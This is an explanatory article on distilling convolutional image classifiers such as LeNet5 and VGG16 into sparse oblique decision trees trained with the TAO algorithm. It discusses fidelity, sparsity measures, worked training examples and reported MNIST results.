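# Distilling convolutional networks into oblique decision trees: fidelity and sparsity from small to large image classifiers

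## Replacing part of an image classifier with a decision tree

An image classifier assigns each image to one class from a fixed list, such as the ten handwritten digits. Convolutional neural networks do this accurately by passing the image through many layers of weighted sums, but when a network has hundreds of thousands or millions of weights, a person has no practical way to trace how it classified a particular image. A decision tree puts its input through a short sequence of yes-or-no tests that ends at a leaf with a class label, so anyone can read the tests behind a prediction. But trees working directly on pixels make many more mistakes than convolutional networks.

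A small decision tree can be trained to replace the final layers of a network while the early layers are kept. *Sparse Oblique Decision Trees* (Hada, Carreira-Perpiñán and Zharmagambetov, 2022) does this with two networks, LeNet5 and VGG16. Such a tree explains something about the network only if it predicts the same classes as the layers it replaces and is small enough to read.

### From pixels to features, and from features to a class

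A grey-scale image enters the network as a grid of brightness values. A convolutional layer has a set of filters, each a small grid of weights. The layer slides each filter across the image, and at each position it multiplies the weights by the values underneath and adds up the products. A function called ReLU then replaces negative sums with zero. The resulting grid is a feature map, and a layer with 20 filters produces 20 maps, one per channel. A pooling layer shrinks each map. Max pooling with a 2 × 2 window, for example, keeps only the largest value in each block of four. Later convolutional layers repeat the procedure on the maps from earlier layers, and each of their filters spans all of those maps.

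LeNet5 comes from *Gradient-Based Learning Applied to Document Recognition*, in which LeCun, Bottou and colleagues compared methods for reading handwritten characters in 1998. The version that Hada and colleagues trained takes 28 × 28 pixel digits from MNIST, a standard collection of 70,000 labelled images. Its first layer has 20 filters of 5 × 5 weights. Each filter fits into a row of 28 pixels at 24 positions, so it produces a 24 × 24 map, which pooling reduces to 12 × 12. The second convolutional layer has 50 filters of the same size, which produce 50 maps of 8 × 8, and pooling reduces these to 4 × 4. The image is then represented by 50 × 4 × 4 = 800 numbers.

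Fully connected layers take over from there. Every unit in such a layer computes a weighted sum of all the outputs of the layer before it. LeNet5 has one fully connected layer of 500 units and then one of ten units, one for each digit, and the digit with the largest output is the prediction. If x is the image, F the convolutional part and g the fully connected part, then

f(x) = g(F(x)), with z = F(x),

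where f is the whole network and z is the list of 800 numbers that passes from one part to the other. F is the feature extractor and g the classifier. Most of the network's weights sit in g: counting from the layer sizes, g has about 405,500 adjustable numbers and F about 25,600.

The VGG16 in the same experiments is a much larger network of the same general plan. It sorts colour photographs of 64 × 64 pixels into sixteen classes from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Its thirteen convolutional layers use 3 × 3 filters with padding, so convolution leaves the size of a map unchanged. Four pooling steps halve each side from 64 to 32, 16, 8 and 4. The last convolutional layer has 512 filters, so z has 512 × 4 × 4 = 8,192 entries. The three fully connected layers that follow have roughly 50 million weights.

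A feature here is a single entry of z, the output of one unit at one position in one feature map. Counting the features a tree uses is different from counting the maps it uses. For example, a tree that takes one position from each of LeNet5's 50 maps uses only 50 of the 800 features, about 6%, but it uses every map. A feature's position also limits which pixels can affect it. The filter and pooling sizes imply that each feature in LeNet5 depends on a 16 × 16 patch of the image, and the sixteen positions in a map correspond to sixteen overlapping patches. In the VGG16, the same calculation gives a patch wider than the whole 64-pixel image, so position limits the pixels much less.

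The network is trained as a whole, so the researcher chooses the boundary between F and g afterwards. Hada and colleagues point out that LeNet5 and VGG have an obvious boundary after the last convolutional layer, whereas it is less clear in some later architectures, such as ResNets. The boundary could also be at either end of the network. If F is empty, the features are the pixels and the tree has to replace the entire network, while an empty g makes the network's outputs the features and leaves the tree nothing to replace.

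### Splits and trees

A decision tree consists of decision nodes, each with a test that sends an input to the left or the right child, and leaves, each with a class label. The test at a node is its split. In an axis-aligned tree every split compares a single feature with a constant, as in x₁ > 0.5. In an oblique tree every split compares a weighted sum of features with a threshold. Murthy, Kasif and Salzberg, in *A System for Induction of Oblique Decision Trees*, write the oblique test for d features as

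a₁x₁ + a₂x₂ + … + a_d x_d + a_{d+1} > 0.

Axis-aligned trees are a special case of oblique trees in which each test has only one nonzero weight. Their splits cut the feature space into boxes, while oblique splits cut it into regions with flat sides at any angle.

Suppose there are two features, each spread evenly between 0 and 1, and an input belongs to class A exactly when x₁ + x₂ > 1. The boundary is a diagonal of the unit square, so one oblique split with both weights equal to 1 separates the classes without error. An axis-aligned tree has to approximate the diagonal with a staircase. If it cuts x₁ into m equal strips and splits each at the x₂ value where the diagonal crosses the middle of the strip, it misclassifies 1/(4m) of the square. With ten strips, the tree needs 19 splits and misclassifies 2.5% of inputs. Reducing the error to 1% takes 25 strips and 49 splits. Kairgeldin and Carreira-Perpiñán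 (2025), in *Neurosymbolic models based on hybrids of convolutional neural networks and decision trees*, show a less tidy case with two features, in which an axis-aligned tree with 15 leaves had 4% error and an oblique tree with five leaves had 2%.

But with 8,192 features, an unrestricted oblique split has 8,192 weights, which makes it very hard for a person to interpret. A sparse oblique tree is a compromise in which each split can combine several features, but most of its weights are exactly zero. The Tree Alternating Optimization (TAO) algorithm trains such trees by penalising nonzero weights.

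The trees so far are hard trees, in which an input follows one path to one leaf. In a soft tree, each split sends the input both ways, with probabilities that sum to one, such as 0.9 to the right and 0.1 to the left. After five levels, all 32 leaves have received some share of the input, and the tree's output is the average of the leaves' outputs, weighted by those shares. Because this average changes smoothly with the tree's parameters, ordinary gradient methods can train the tree. In *Distilling a Neural Network Into a Soft Decision Tree*, Frosst and Hinton (2017) aimed to make individual decisions easier to explain, and used a trained network to build a soft tree that generalised better than one fitted to the data directly. Kairgeldin and Carreira-Perpiñán object that a soft tree is itself a black box, since the output for every input depends on every parameter, and that converting it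 to a hard tree afterwards loses considerable accuracy. The first objection seems weaker when one path carries nearly all the probability, but the definition of a soft tree doesn't guarantee this.

### Training the tree on the network's own outputs

Distillation means training one model, the student, to reproduce the predictions of another, the teacher. Here the teacher is g and the student is a tree T. The researcher runs every training image xₙ through the network and records the features zₙ = F(xₙ) and the class that g predicts from them. T learns from these pairs to predict the same class from the features. Replacing g with T gives the hybrid classifier T(F(x)). Kairgeldin and Carreira-Perpiñán ask only that T be "approximately functionally equivalent" to g, meaning that the predictions match on the training and test images. For this purpose, it does not matter that T and g may differ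 greatly on feature vectors that no real image produces.

Distillation often uses all of the teacher's class probabilities, which show, for example, that a certain 4 looks a little like a 9. The trees here have one fixed label at each leaf, so they reproduce only the teacher's most probable class.

Hada and colleagues trained their trees on the true labels rather than the network's outputs. They regard the two as equivalent because their networks make almost no errors on the training images. This is reasonable for VGG16, whose training error of 0.2% on 16,000 photographs means that only about 32 labels would change. The choice would matter for a network with a larger training error, because a tree trained on the true labels would not be trained to reproduce the network's mistakes.

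Researchers began training trees on networks' predictions in the 1990s, as part of a field called rule extraction. *A Survey of Neural Trees* (2022) uses the older term "pedagogical" for methods that treat the network as a black box, and "decompositional" for those that use its internal parts. The best-known pedagogical method, TREPAN, labels the training examples with the network's predictions, then generates and labels artificial examples wherever a branch has too few. It first expands the node that many inputs reach and where the tree still disagrees with the network. In *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks*, Craven and Shavlik tested TREPAN on four data sets, including heart-disease records and DNA sequences. The trees, limited to 15 decision nodes, agreed with their networks on between 85.7% and 95.9% of test examples. But the networks had a single hidden layer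 of at most 40 units, and the inputs had at most 64 features. Hada and colleagues argue that on problems this small, an axis-aligned tree fitted directly to the data already performed almost as well as the network, and that the algorithms of the time could not have produced faithful trees for modern image classifiers.

Replacing g alone is easier than replacing f. A tree that replaces all of f has to find combinations of raw pixels that identify a digit regardless of its position or slant. A tree for g can use the convolutional layers' features, which training has already adjusted so that a few more layers can tell the classes apart. On MNIST, the best sparse oblique tree on raw pixels that Hada and colleagues cite has 75 nodes and a test error of 5.69%, while their tree on LeNet5's features has 27 nodes and a test error of 1.67%. *Towards a theory of model distillation* (2024) adds theoretical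 support. It gives an algorithm that uses a network's internal representation as well as its outputs to distil the network into a decision tree in polynomial time, although learning decision trees from scratch is NP-hard. The result assumes that the representation encodes each partial path of the tree as a linear function, which is plausible for some networks but unproven for LeNet5 or VGG16.

The drawback is that F stays unexplained. A tree on features can show that a certain group of units separates airliners from lions, but it does not show what those units respond to in a photograph. Hada and colleagues say the field has no systematic way to answer that question.

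### Fidelity is not accuracy

Accuracy is the share of test images that a classifier labels correctly. Fidelity is the share on which the tree and the network predict the same class, whether or not that class is correct. A tree can be accurate but unfaithful if it misclassifies different images than the network does.

People who use distillation to make models smaller often care little about fidelity. *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?* (2021) found that students can predict very differently from their teachers even when they have the capacity to match them perfectly, and *Revisiting Knowledge Distillation* (2025) cites evidence that higher fidelity does not necessarily improve generalisation. *On the Generalization vs Fidelity Paradox in Knowledge Distillation* (2025) reports only a weak correlation between teacher-student agreement and the student's performance on reasoning and instruction-following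 tasks. Low fidelity is tolerable in a compressed model that works well, but not in an explanation, because a tree that disagrees with the network on an image explains nothing about the network's prediction there. *NN2Rules* (2022), a method for extracting lists of rules from networks, adds that fidelity on the network's errors is especially important, since people often want explanations to find out why a model failed.

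Published work often gives the error of the network and the error of the tree but no fidelity. The two errors do limit how far the classifiers can disagree. Let the network be wrong on a share a of the test images, the tree on a share b, and both of them on a share c. When both are right they agree. When exactly one is right they disagree, and this happens on a share a + b − 2c. When both are wrong they may or may not pick the same wrong class, which adds anything from 0 to c. The disagreement therefore lies between a + b − 2c and a + b − c. Since c is at least zero, it cannot exceed a + b. Since c is at most the smaller of a and b, it cannot fall below a + b − 2 min(a, b), which is |a − b|. So

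|a − b| ≤ disagreement ≤ a + b.

If the network misclassifies 50 of 1,000 test images and the tree misclassifies 70, fidelity can be anywhere from 88% to 98%. It is 98% if the tree repeats all 50 of the network's errors with the same wrong classes, because the two then disagree only on the tree's 20 other errors. It is 88% if they never misclassify the same image, because they then disagree on 120 images. Knowing that both misclassify the same 40 images would narrow the range to between 40 and 80 disagreements, but papers seldom report that overlap.

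Craven and Shavlik did measure fidelity directly, and found that similar gaps in accuracy can come with very different rates of disagreement. On the heart-disease data, the network was right 84.5% of the time and the tree 81.8%, a gap of 2.7 points, and the two disagreed on 5.9% of test cases. On a set of DNA sequences known as promoters, the gap was almost the same, 3.0 points, but the two disagreed on 14.3% of test cases.

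### Counting sparsity

Sparsity has no single measure. Consider a small tree on LeNet5's 800 features, in which the root weighs features 3, 17 and 40, its left child weighs features 17 and 52, and its right child tests feature 3 alone. There are several ways to state its size:

- Distinct features: four (3, 17, 40 and 52), or 0.5% of the 800.
- Nonzero weights: six, because two of the features appear in two splits each. The three splits could have had 2,400.
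- Nodes: seven, of which three are decision nodes and four are leaves. A binary tree always has one more leaf than it has decision nodes, so any one of these counts fixes the other two.
- Depth: two, the largest number of tests on any path.
- Weights on a single path: five if the input goes left at the root and four if it goes right. This is what a person has to read to follow one prediction.

The number of classes sets a minimum for some of these counts. A tree that can predict all ten digits needs at least ten leaves and therefore at least 19 nodes, and one that can predict sixteen classes needs at least 31 nodes.

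A tree can be small by one measure and large by another. Murthy and colleagues warned that an oblique tree with fewer leaves than an axis-aligned one may still contain more information, since each of its tests is more complex. Feature counts can instead make an axis-aligned tree look simpler than it is. Hada and colleagues trained an axis-aligned tree that used 619 of VGG16's 8,192 features, while their chosen sparse oblique tree used 1,366, but the axis-aligned tree had 1,381 nodes and the oblique tree had 39.

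## How a sparse oblique tree is trained

Most decision trees used in practice come from greedy algorithms such as CART, which dates from the 1980s. CART starts with all the training images at the root and chooses the split that makes the two groups as pure as possible, where a pure group contains images of only one class. It then splits each group in the same way, never changing an earlier split. Once the tree is large, CART prunes it.

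CART chooses an axis-aligned split by trying every feature with every useful threshold and keeping the purest result, but the purest split at one node may be a poor start for the rest of the tree. Suppose two features are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and an input belongs to class A when exactly one of them is above 0.5. Three splits classify every input correctly, but any single-feature split at the root leaves both groups half A, so purity doesn't distinguish the two relevant features from the others. With thousands of other features, CART will probably split on an irrelevant one first. Chi (2025) points out in *Optimizing High-Dimensional Oblique Splits* that axis-aligned trees are inconsistent on this problem, meaning that they may not approach the right answer even with unlimited data.

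A network's features are hard for axis-aligned trees to handle. Hada and colleagues argue that axis-aligned splits are ill-suited to data with many correlated features. Their axis-aligned tree on VGG16's features has 1,381 nodes, probably because it needs staircases of splits.

A different problem with growing oblique trees greedily is the size of the search. The running time of the iterative method that Chi studies must grow at least in proportion to the number of ways to choose the features a split needs. VGG16's 8,192 features form about 34 million pairs and 92 billion triples. CART's method for oblique splits adjusts one weight at a time. According to Carreira-Perpiñán and Tavallali's *Alternating Optimization of Decision Trees, with Application to Learning Sparse Oblique Trees*, this tends to get stuck in poor solutions because impurity jumps whenever an image crosses the boundary. OC1,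 the algorithm of Murthy and colleagues, adds restarts and random perturbations, but Carreira-Perpiñán and Tavallali consider the practical improvement marginal.

### Why gradients do not help

A neural network learns by gradient descent, which calculates how a small change in each weight would affect the loss and then changes all the weights together. This method doesn't work on a hard tree. If a weight at a split changes slightly, usually no image crosses to the other side, so every prediction stays the same and the gradient is zero. When an image does cross, the loss can jump, and the gradient doesn't exist at the jump.

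*Efficient non-greedy optimization of decision trees* (2015) gets around this by minimizing an upper bound on the loss, which does have useful gradients. Each update must find the leaf with the largest sum of score and loss. The paper shortens this search by considering only leaves reached by changing at most one decision, which leaves d + 1 candidates in a tree of depth d. But reducing the upper bound does not necessarily reduce the loss, and Carreira-Perpiñán and Tavallali note that the method can leave a tree slightly worse than it started.

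### The objective and the two results behind TAO

Carreira-Perpiñán and Tavallali introduced TAO in 2018. It starts with a whole tree, keeps the structure fixed, and repeatedly improves the splits and leaf labels. At decision node i, an image with features z goes right if wᵢ·z + bᵢ ≥ 0 and left otherwise, where wᵢ is the list of weights and bᵢ sets the threshold. If Θ stands for all the weights, thresholds and leaf labels, TAO tries to minimise

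E(Θ) = Σₙ L(yₙ, T(zₙ; Θ)) + λ Σᵢ ‖wᵢ‖₁.

The first sum runs over the training images. In the original version, L is 0 if the tree predicts yₙ and 1 otherwise, so the sum counts errors. The second sum runs over the decision nodes, and ‖wᵢ‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the weights at node i. If λ is 0.5, for example, weights whose absolute values total 10 add as much to the objective as five misclassified images.

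Minimising E over all the nodes at once is very hard, but two results let TAO split the problem into small ones. The separability result is that TAO can optimise any two nodes independently, with the rest of the tree fixed, if neither is a descendant of the other. Each image follows one path, so no image passes through both nodes, and the errors among images that reach one node do not depend on the other node's split. The penalty also has a separate term for each node. Nodes at the same depth are never descendants of each other, so TAO can optimise them all in parallel.

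The reduced-problem result shows how to optimize a single node. At a leaf, the best label is the most common class among the images that reach it. At a decision node, TAO holds the subtrees below fixed, so each image has only two possible outcomes. TAO runs each image through both subtrees and checks which predictions are correct. If only one is correct, that direction becomes the image's pseudolabel. If both are correct or both are wrong, the split cannot change whether the tree classifies the image correctly, so TAO leaves the image out. The task is then to find a split that sends as many of the remaining images as possible in the direction of their pseudolabels, with the penalty added. This is binary classification, for which good software already exists.

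### One pass through a small tree

A small example is a tree of depth 2 with two features, z₁ and z₂, trained on six images of the digits 4, 7 and 9. Its initial splits are arbitrary. The root sends an image right if z₁ ≥ 6, the left node sends it right if z₂ ≥ 5, and the right node sends it right if z₁ + z₂ ≥ 3.

TAO works from the bottom up, so it begins with the leaves. Images A, B, C and E reach the leftmost leaf. Two of them are 4s, so the leaf takes the label 4. The next leaf receives only D and takes the label 7. Under the right node, the left leaf is empty and keeps its arbitrary starting label of 4. The right leaf receives F and takes the label 9. The tree now misclassifies C and E.

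TAO next moves to the two decision nodes above the leaves. It skips the right node because only F reaches it. Five images reach the left node, where going left means a prediction of 4 and going right means 7. The 4s get the pseudolabel "left" and the 7s get "right". E is a 9, so both predictions are wrong and E gets no pseudolabel. Neither feature alone separates A and B from C and D, but the oblique split z₂ − z₁ ≥ 1 does. With this split, only E is still misclassified.

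At the root, TAO runs every image through both subtrees, using the new split at the left node:

| Image | (z₁, z₂) | Class | Pseudolabel at left node | Left subtree predicts | Right subtree predicts | Pseudolabel at root |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 1) | 4 | left | 4 | 4 | none |
| B | (3, 3) | 4 | left | 4 | 9 | left |
| C | (1, 3) | 7 | right | 7 | 9 | left |
| D | (3, 6) | 7 | right | 7 | 9 | left |
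| E | (5, 2) | 9 | none | 4 | 9 | right |
| F | (8, 1) | 9 | does not reach it | 4 | 9 | right |

Image A has no pseudolabel at the root because both subtrees classify it correctly. The split z₁ ≥ 4 sends each of the other five images to the subtree that classifies it correctly, so the tree now makes no errors. Both images that reach the right node are 9s, so a single leaf can replace that subtree. The finished tree has two splits, three nonzero weights and three leaves, one for each digit.

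In this example every pseudolabel counts equally. *An Experimental Comparison of Old and New Decision Tree Algorithms* (2019) describes a more general version in which each image has a weight, because choosing the wrong child can increase the loss more for some images than for others. Kairgeldin and Carreira-Perpiñán define this weight as the difference in loss between the two children. When the loss only counts errors, the difference is 1 for an image with a pseudolabel and 0 for an image without one.

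Training repeats these passes because each new split changes which images reach the nodes below it. Carreira-Perpiñán and Tavallali also tried working from the top down and alternating between the two directions, but the results differed little.

### Fitting the split at a node

The best split in the example is easy to find by eye. In general, finding the weighted sum that makes the fewest errors is NP-hard, so no known method can do it efficiently in every case. Hada and colleagues use logistic regression as a surrogate, which means that they minimise a smoother quantity in place of the error count. If sₙ is +1 for the pseudolabel "right" and −1 for "left", they choose w and b to minimise

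Σₙ log(1 + exp(−sₙ(w·zₙ + b))) + λ‖w‖₁,

where the sum covers the images with a pseudolabel at that node. This function is convex, so it has no poor local minima, and a standard package called LIBLINEAR can minimise it. The 2018 experiments used the same package with a linear support vector machine, a classifier that replaces the logarithm with a different penalty for errors.

The surrogate can still choose a worse split than the old one. An image on the wrong side of the boundary with a score of 10 adds about 10 to the logistic loss, whereas moving an image from just on the right side to just on the wrong side barely increases the loss. Logistic regression may therefore misclassify several borderline images to reduce the loss on one distant image. To guarantee that E never rises, TAO has to compare each new split with the old one on the true reduced problem, which counts errors and includes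 the penalty, and keep the old split if the new one is no better. Kairgeldin and Carreira-Perpiñán say that this check is often unnecessary in practice. Leaves don't need the check because a majority vote is already the exact solution.

### How the penalty removes weights and nodes

The absolute values in the penalty can make weights exactly zero, as the root of the small tree shows. Five images have pseudolabels there, and two of those are "right". If both weights are zero, the best that logistic regression can do is to give every image a probability of 2/5 of going right. Increasing the weight on z₁ from zero then reduces the loss at a rate of

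0.6 × (5 + 8) − 0.4 × (3 + 1 + 3) = 5,

where the first bracket holds the z₁ values of the two images labelled "right" and the second those of the three labelled "left". The same calculation for z₂ gives −3, so a negative weight on z₂ would reduce the loss at a rate of 3. Moving either weight away from zero raises the penalty at a rate of λ. When λ is 5 or more, neither weight is worth its cost and both stay at zero. When λ is just below 5, only z₁ gets a nonzero weight.

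A node with no nonzero weights sends every image the same way. In the example, a root like this would send all six images left, and none would reach the right branch, which holds the tree's only leaf for 9. At the end of training, TAO removes such dead branches and replaces any subtree whose images all have the same class with a leaf. It waits until then because a later pass might send images back to an empty branch or mix the classes in a pure subtree. These steps let TAO reduce the size of a tree without searching over tree structures.

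These rates are sums over images, so they are smaller at a node that few images reach, while λ stays the same. The split at such a node is usually sparser than the root's, and Kairgeldin and Carreira-Perpiñán add the exponent α to control this imbalance. For the same reason, the effect of a given λ depends on the size of the training set. If the feature values are of similar magnitude, λ = 1 favors sparsity more strongly in a tree trained on 16,000 photographs than in one trained on 60,000 digits.

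### A path of trees, and its cost

No single λ is correct, so researchers train a series of trees and choose among them. Carreira-Perpiñán and Tavallali started with a weak penalty and increased it step by step, using each finished tree as the starting point for the next. They did this on MNIST with raw pixels as the features, starting from an oblique CART tree with a depth of 12:

| Tree | Splits | Training error | Test error |
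|---|---|---|---|
| Oblique CART tree at the start | 410 | 1.95% | 11.03% |
| TAO, weakest penalty | 230 | 0.09% | 5.66% |
| TAO, λ ≈ 11 | 37 | 4.27% | 5.69% |
| TAO, λ = 100 | 16 | 10.61% | 10.19% |

The CART tree and the first TAO tree begin with the same structure, so TAO halved the test error mainly by finding better splits for that structure. Increasing λ to about 11 then removed 193 splits with almost no increase in test error, but the training error rose from 0.09% to 4.27%. This matters for a mimic tree, which can lose fidelity on the training images even when its test error stays flat. At λ = 100 the tree is small enough to read in full, but its test error is nearly as high as CART's. Hada and colleagues recommend choosing the sparsest tree whose accuracy on a separate validation set is close to the highest.

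Training is fast enough to make such a series practical. Each training image reaches at most one node at a given depth, so fitting all the splits at that depth takes no more computation than one logistic regression on the whole training set. A complete pass therefore takes at most that much computation times the depth of the tree, and usually less, because images without a pseudolabel are left out of the fits. In the MNIST experiments, TAO typically stopped after about seven passes, and training for each value of λ took from one minute for trees of depth 4 to four minutes for trees of depth 12.

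### Where TAO can fall short

TAO stops when it can no longer improve any one group of nodes with the others fixed. Changing several levels at once might still produce a better tree, and Carreira-Perpiñán and Tavallali have no guarantee of how close a TAO tree is to the best possible one. A TAO tree may therefore fail to match a network either because no small tree can or because the algorithm did not find one that does.

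The result also depends on the starting tree. Hada and colleagues use a complete tree with random weights and choose its depth by hand. Since TAO can remove nodes but never add them, a tree that starts at depth 6 can't end up with more than 64 leaves. Carreira-Perpiñán and Tavallali recommend starting with a tree that is too large and letting the penalty prune it. They found that starting from random trees worked about as well as starting from CART trees, so the starting weights seem to matter less than having a large enough tree.

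There is some outside evidence of a drawback to local search. *Flexible Modeling and Multitask Learning using Differentiable Tree Ensembles* (2022) compared its own implementation of TAO with soft trees, tuning the depth of both between 2 and 10. In most cases the best soft tree was shallower than the best oblique TAO tree. The paper suggests this may be because gradient descent adjusts all of a soft tree's parameters together, while TAO improves a tree piece by piece.

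TAO also cannot train the tree and the feature extractor F together. Adjusting F would require a gradient through the tree, and that gradient is zero almost everywhere. Kairgeldin and Carreira-Perpiñán do not regard this as a limitation when the aim is to understand an existing network, and they seem right, because joint training would change the features the tree is supposed to explain. The limitation would matter to someone who wanted the most accurate combination of convolutional layers and a tree.

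### Training hard oblique trees by gradient descent

A hard tree can have useful gradients if its output is a set of scores instead of a single label. Panda, Genest and Easwaran (2026), in *Approximation-Free Differentiable Oblique Decision Trees*, build a small neural network, DTSemNet, that always selects the same leaf as the tree. For each decision node i it computes Iᵢ = wᵢ·z + bᵢ, and from this two numbers:

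Rᵢ = max(0, Iᵢ) and Lᵢ = max(0, −Iᵢ).

Rᵢ is positive if the image should go right at node i, and Lᵢ is positive if it should go left. A leaf's score is the sum of these numbers over all the decision nodes, except that it leaves out Rᵢ if the leaf is in node i's left subtree and Lᵢ if it is in the right subtree. If the leaf is not below node i, its score includes both.

For the leaf that the image reaches, the numbers left out of the score are all zero, so the score equals the full total. Every other leaf is on the wrong side of at least one split, so its score is missing at least one positive number. The highest-scoring leaf is therefore always the one the tree would choose.

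In the finished tree from the example, the root computes I₁ = z₁ − 4 and its left node computes I₂ = z₂ − z₁ − 1. For image C, with features (1, 3), I₁ is −3 and I₂ is 1, so L₁ = 3, R₂ = 1, and R₁ and L₂ are zero. The leaf for 4 scores L₁ + L₂ = 3, the leaf for 7 scores L₁ + R₂ = 4, and the leaf for 9 scores R₁ + R₂ + L₂ = 1. The leaf for 7 correctly scores highest. If a weight changes slightly, these scores change slightly too, even when the same leaf still scores highest, so gradient descent can use them to adjust the weights. If several leaves share a class, that class takes the highest of their scores.

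Panda and colleagues call DTSemNet approximation-free because the trained network and the resulting tree make identical predictions, whereas converting a soft tree to a hard one can change its predictions. Training still minimises a loss based on scores rather than the number of errors, so DTSemNet relies on a surrogate, as TAO does. Unlike TAO's surrogate, DTSemNet's covers the whole tree at once.

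In their tests, DTSemNet had the highest average accuracy on all eight of the larger classification data sets, and TAO averaged 1.1% below the best score. On MNIST pixels, with trees of height 8, DTSemNet reached 96.16%, TAO 95.05% and CART 85.59%. DTSemNet led TAO by 1.8 points on a set of letters described by 16 features, but by only 0.2 points on protein data, which is within the variation between runs. DTSemNet took 306 seconds to train on MNIST, and TAO took 1,200.

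Panda and colleagues did not run TAO because they had no public code for it. They copied its accuracy and training time from earlier papers, so the time difference partly reflects different computers. The copied scores are even less certain for a second group of 14 small data sets, where TAO falls 7.4% behind the best score on average. CRO-DT, an evolutionary method that builds only axis-aligned trees, falls behind by a similar 7.3%, which suggests that the TAO trees in this group may have been axis-aligned too. UC Merced now offers a Python implementation of TAO, dated 22 July 2026, so researchers can run the two methods side by side.

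The comparison covers accuracy and training time but not sparsity (the number of nonzero weights), which matters for explaining image classifiers. Plain gradient descent rarely makes a weight exactly zero. DTSemNet also requires choosing the tree's height by hand and has no equivalent of TAO's pruning.

Panda and colleagues also did not try DTSemNet on the features of a convolutional network. Their only image data were MNIST pixels, and they describe the method as unsuitable for high-dimensional inputs like images, where a tree needs many leaves to handle complex shapes. That objection is weaker for a tree that takes z as input instead of pixels. Since gradients can pass through DTSemNet to its inputs, it could in principle also be trained together with F.

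## A small network on handwritten digits: LeNet5 and MNIST

LeNet5 is a convenient first test because it is small and makes few errors. Hada and colleagues trained a version that misclassifies 61 of MNIST's 10,000 test digits (0.61%). They made 100 passes through the training images and used dropout, which switches off a random half of the 500 fully connected units at each step so that the network doesn't depend too heavily on any of them.

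Hada and colleagues then trained trees on the network's 800 features. Each tree started with random weights and a depth of 5, giving it 31 splits and 32 leaves, or about three leaves per digit. They ran TAO for 40 passes, by which point it had roughly converged, and repeated this for a range of λ values.

### Choosing a tree

As λ grows, the training error rises steadily while the test error stays about the same. The two curves eventually meet and roughly coincide from there on. This is probably because a weak penalty lets TAO use extra weights to classify a few unusual training digits correctly. Those weights rarely help classify new digits, so removing them raises the training error but hardly affects the test error. Where the curves coincide, the training error is a fair estimate of how often the tree will misclassify new images.

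The most accurate tree came from λ = 5, but Hada and colleagues chose the tree from λ = 20 as their mimic:

| Tree | Training error | Test error | Test images misclassified | Nodes | Depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| λ = 5 | 0.59% | 1.46% | 146 | 27 | 5 |
| λ = 20 | 1.28% | 1.67% | 167 | 27 | 5 |

The chosen tree (λ = 20) misclassifies 414 more training images and 21 more test images than the λ = 5 tree. Both trees have the same number of nodes, but the larger penalty makes the splits sparser, since the total number of nonzero weights falls as λ grows. The λ = 20 tree leaves 295 of the 800 features (37%) unused. Hada and colleagues don't give this count for the λ = 5 tree, so it's hard to say how much sparsity they gained.

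They gave up little accuracy in exchange. In *An Experimental Comparison of Old and New Decision Tree Algorithms*, the same group trained oblique TAO trees on LeNet5 features ten times, and test accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.18 percentage points. The two trees here differ by 0.21 points, so a different random start might have shrunk or reversed the gap.

Hada and colleagues say that a larger tree could reduce the error further, but the ten trees in the comparison cast some doubt on this. They averaged 167 leaves, against 14 in the λ = 20 tree, and made almost no training errors (0.02%). Their average test error was 1.78%, slightly worse than that of either small tree, although the features may have come from a separately trained LeNet5.

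### How closely the tree follows the network

Hada and colleagues describe the error of the λ = 20 tree as very close to the network's and expect the tree to be a good mimic. The gap is only 1.06 percentage points, but the tree makes 2.7 times as many errors, 167 against 61. Even if it repeats all the network's mistakes, it also misclassifies 106 images that the network gets right.

Given the two test errors, the tree's fidelity on test images is between 97.7% and 98.9%. Hada and colleagues also plot the network's predictions against the tree's in a colour-coded grid, which shows agreement on nearly every image, but they don't give a percentage. The tree is therefore a good stand-in for g on ordinary digits but not on difficult ones, because the network correctly classifies at least 63% of the images the tree gets wrong.

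Fidelity on the training images depends on the network's own training error. Hada and colleagues report this error as 0.00545% and repeat the figure in a shorter workshop paper from 2024. The figure is puzzling because they say they trained on 60,000 images, and 0.00545% of 60,000 is 3.27, which isn't a whole number of images.

One possible explanation is that 0.00545 is a fraction with a percent sign added by mistake, which would mean 0.545%, or exactly 327 images. Another is that the network was trained on only 55,000 images, with the other 5,000 held back for validation, as is common with MNIST. Three errors in 55,000 round to 0.00545%. This second explanation fits better with their remark that their networks have nearly zero training error. It would also account for the validation set, which their method requires but their description of the MNIST experiment doesn't mention. But it contradicts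 the stated training set size of 60,000, and neither paper shows which explanation is correct.

The number of training errors the network made affects how well the true labels could replace its predictions in training the tree. If it made three, the two sets of labels are practically identical, and the λ = 20 tree disagrees with the network on about 1.3% of the training images. If it made 327, the disagreement could be from 0.7% to 1.8%, and the λ = 5 tree would fit the training digits almost as well as the network does.

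### Reading the tree

The λ = 20 tree has 13 splits and 14 leaves, so TAO removed 18 of the 31 splits it started with. The first two splits on each path divide the leaves into four groups:

| First two splits | Leaves that follow |
|---|---|
| left, left | 6 and 2; 0 and 6 |
| left, right | 9 and 2; 7 |
| right, left | 5 |
| right, right | 4 and 9; 1 and 7; 3 and 8 |

Each pair joined by "and" is a pair of sibling leaves, which share a parent, so the last split before them only has to separate those two digits. For example, a typical 4 goes right at the first two splits. A third split separates 4s and 9s from the images of 1, 3, 7 and 8 that took the same route, and a fourth separates the 4s from the 9s. Several of the pairs look alike, including 4 and 9, 3 and 8, and 1 and 7, so the tree generally separates similar digits last. The digit 5 is the easiest to isolate and takes two splits,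 while 1, 3 and 8 take five.

Six digits have one leaf each, and 2, 6, 7 and 9 have two. The two leaves for 7 are on opposite sides of the root, and so are the two for 9. There is little evidence that a digit's two leaves represent different styles of handwriting, such as a 7 with or without a crossbar. Hada and colleagues averaged the training images at each leaf and got blurry digits, which suggests that every leaf holds a variety of shapes. A second leaf could instead be left over from the random starting tree, because TAO has no step that merges leaves from different branches.

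The splits' thresholds are practically zero, and ReLU ensures that no feature is negative. Each split therefore compares two totals, one for the features with positive weights and one for those with negative weights. The image goes right if the first total is larger and left if the second is. The signs of the weights thus give a list of the units that push an image each way, and Hada and colleagues use these lists to design their masks.

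But the lists are fairly long. Hada and colleagues say that each split uses very few features, but the tree's 13 splits use 505 distinct features in total, so they must average at least about 39 nonzero weights each. That is far fewer than the possible 800, and the whole tree has at most 10,400 weights, compared with about 405,500 adjustable numbers in g. Still, a person would struggle to keep 39 weights in mind, especially when following a path with five splits.

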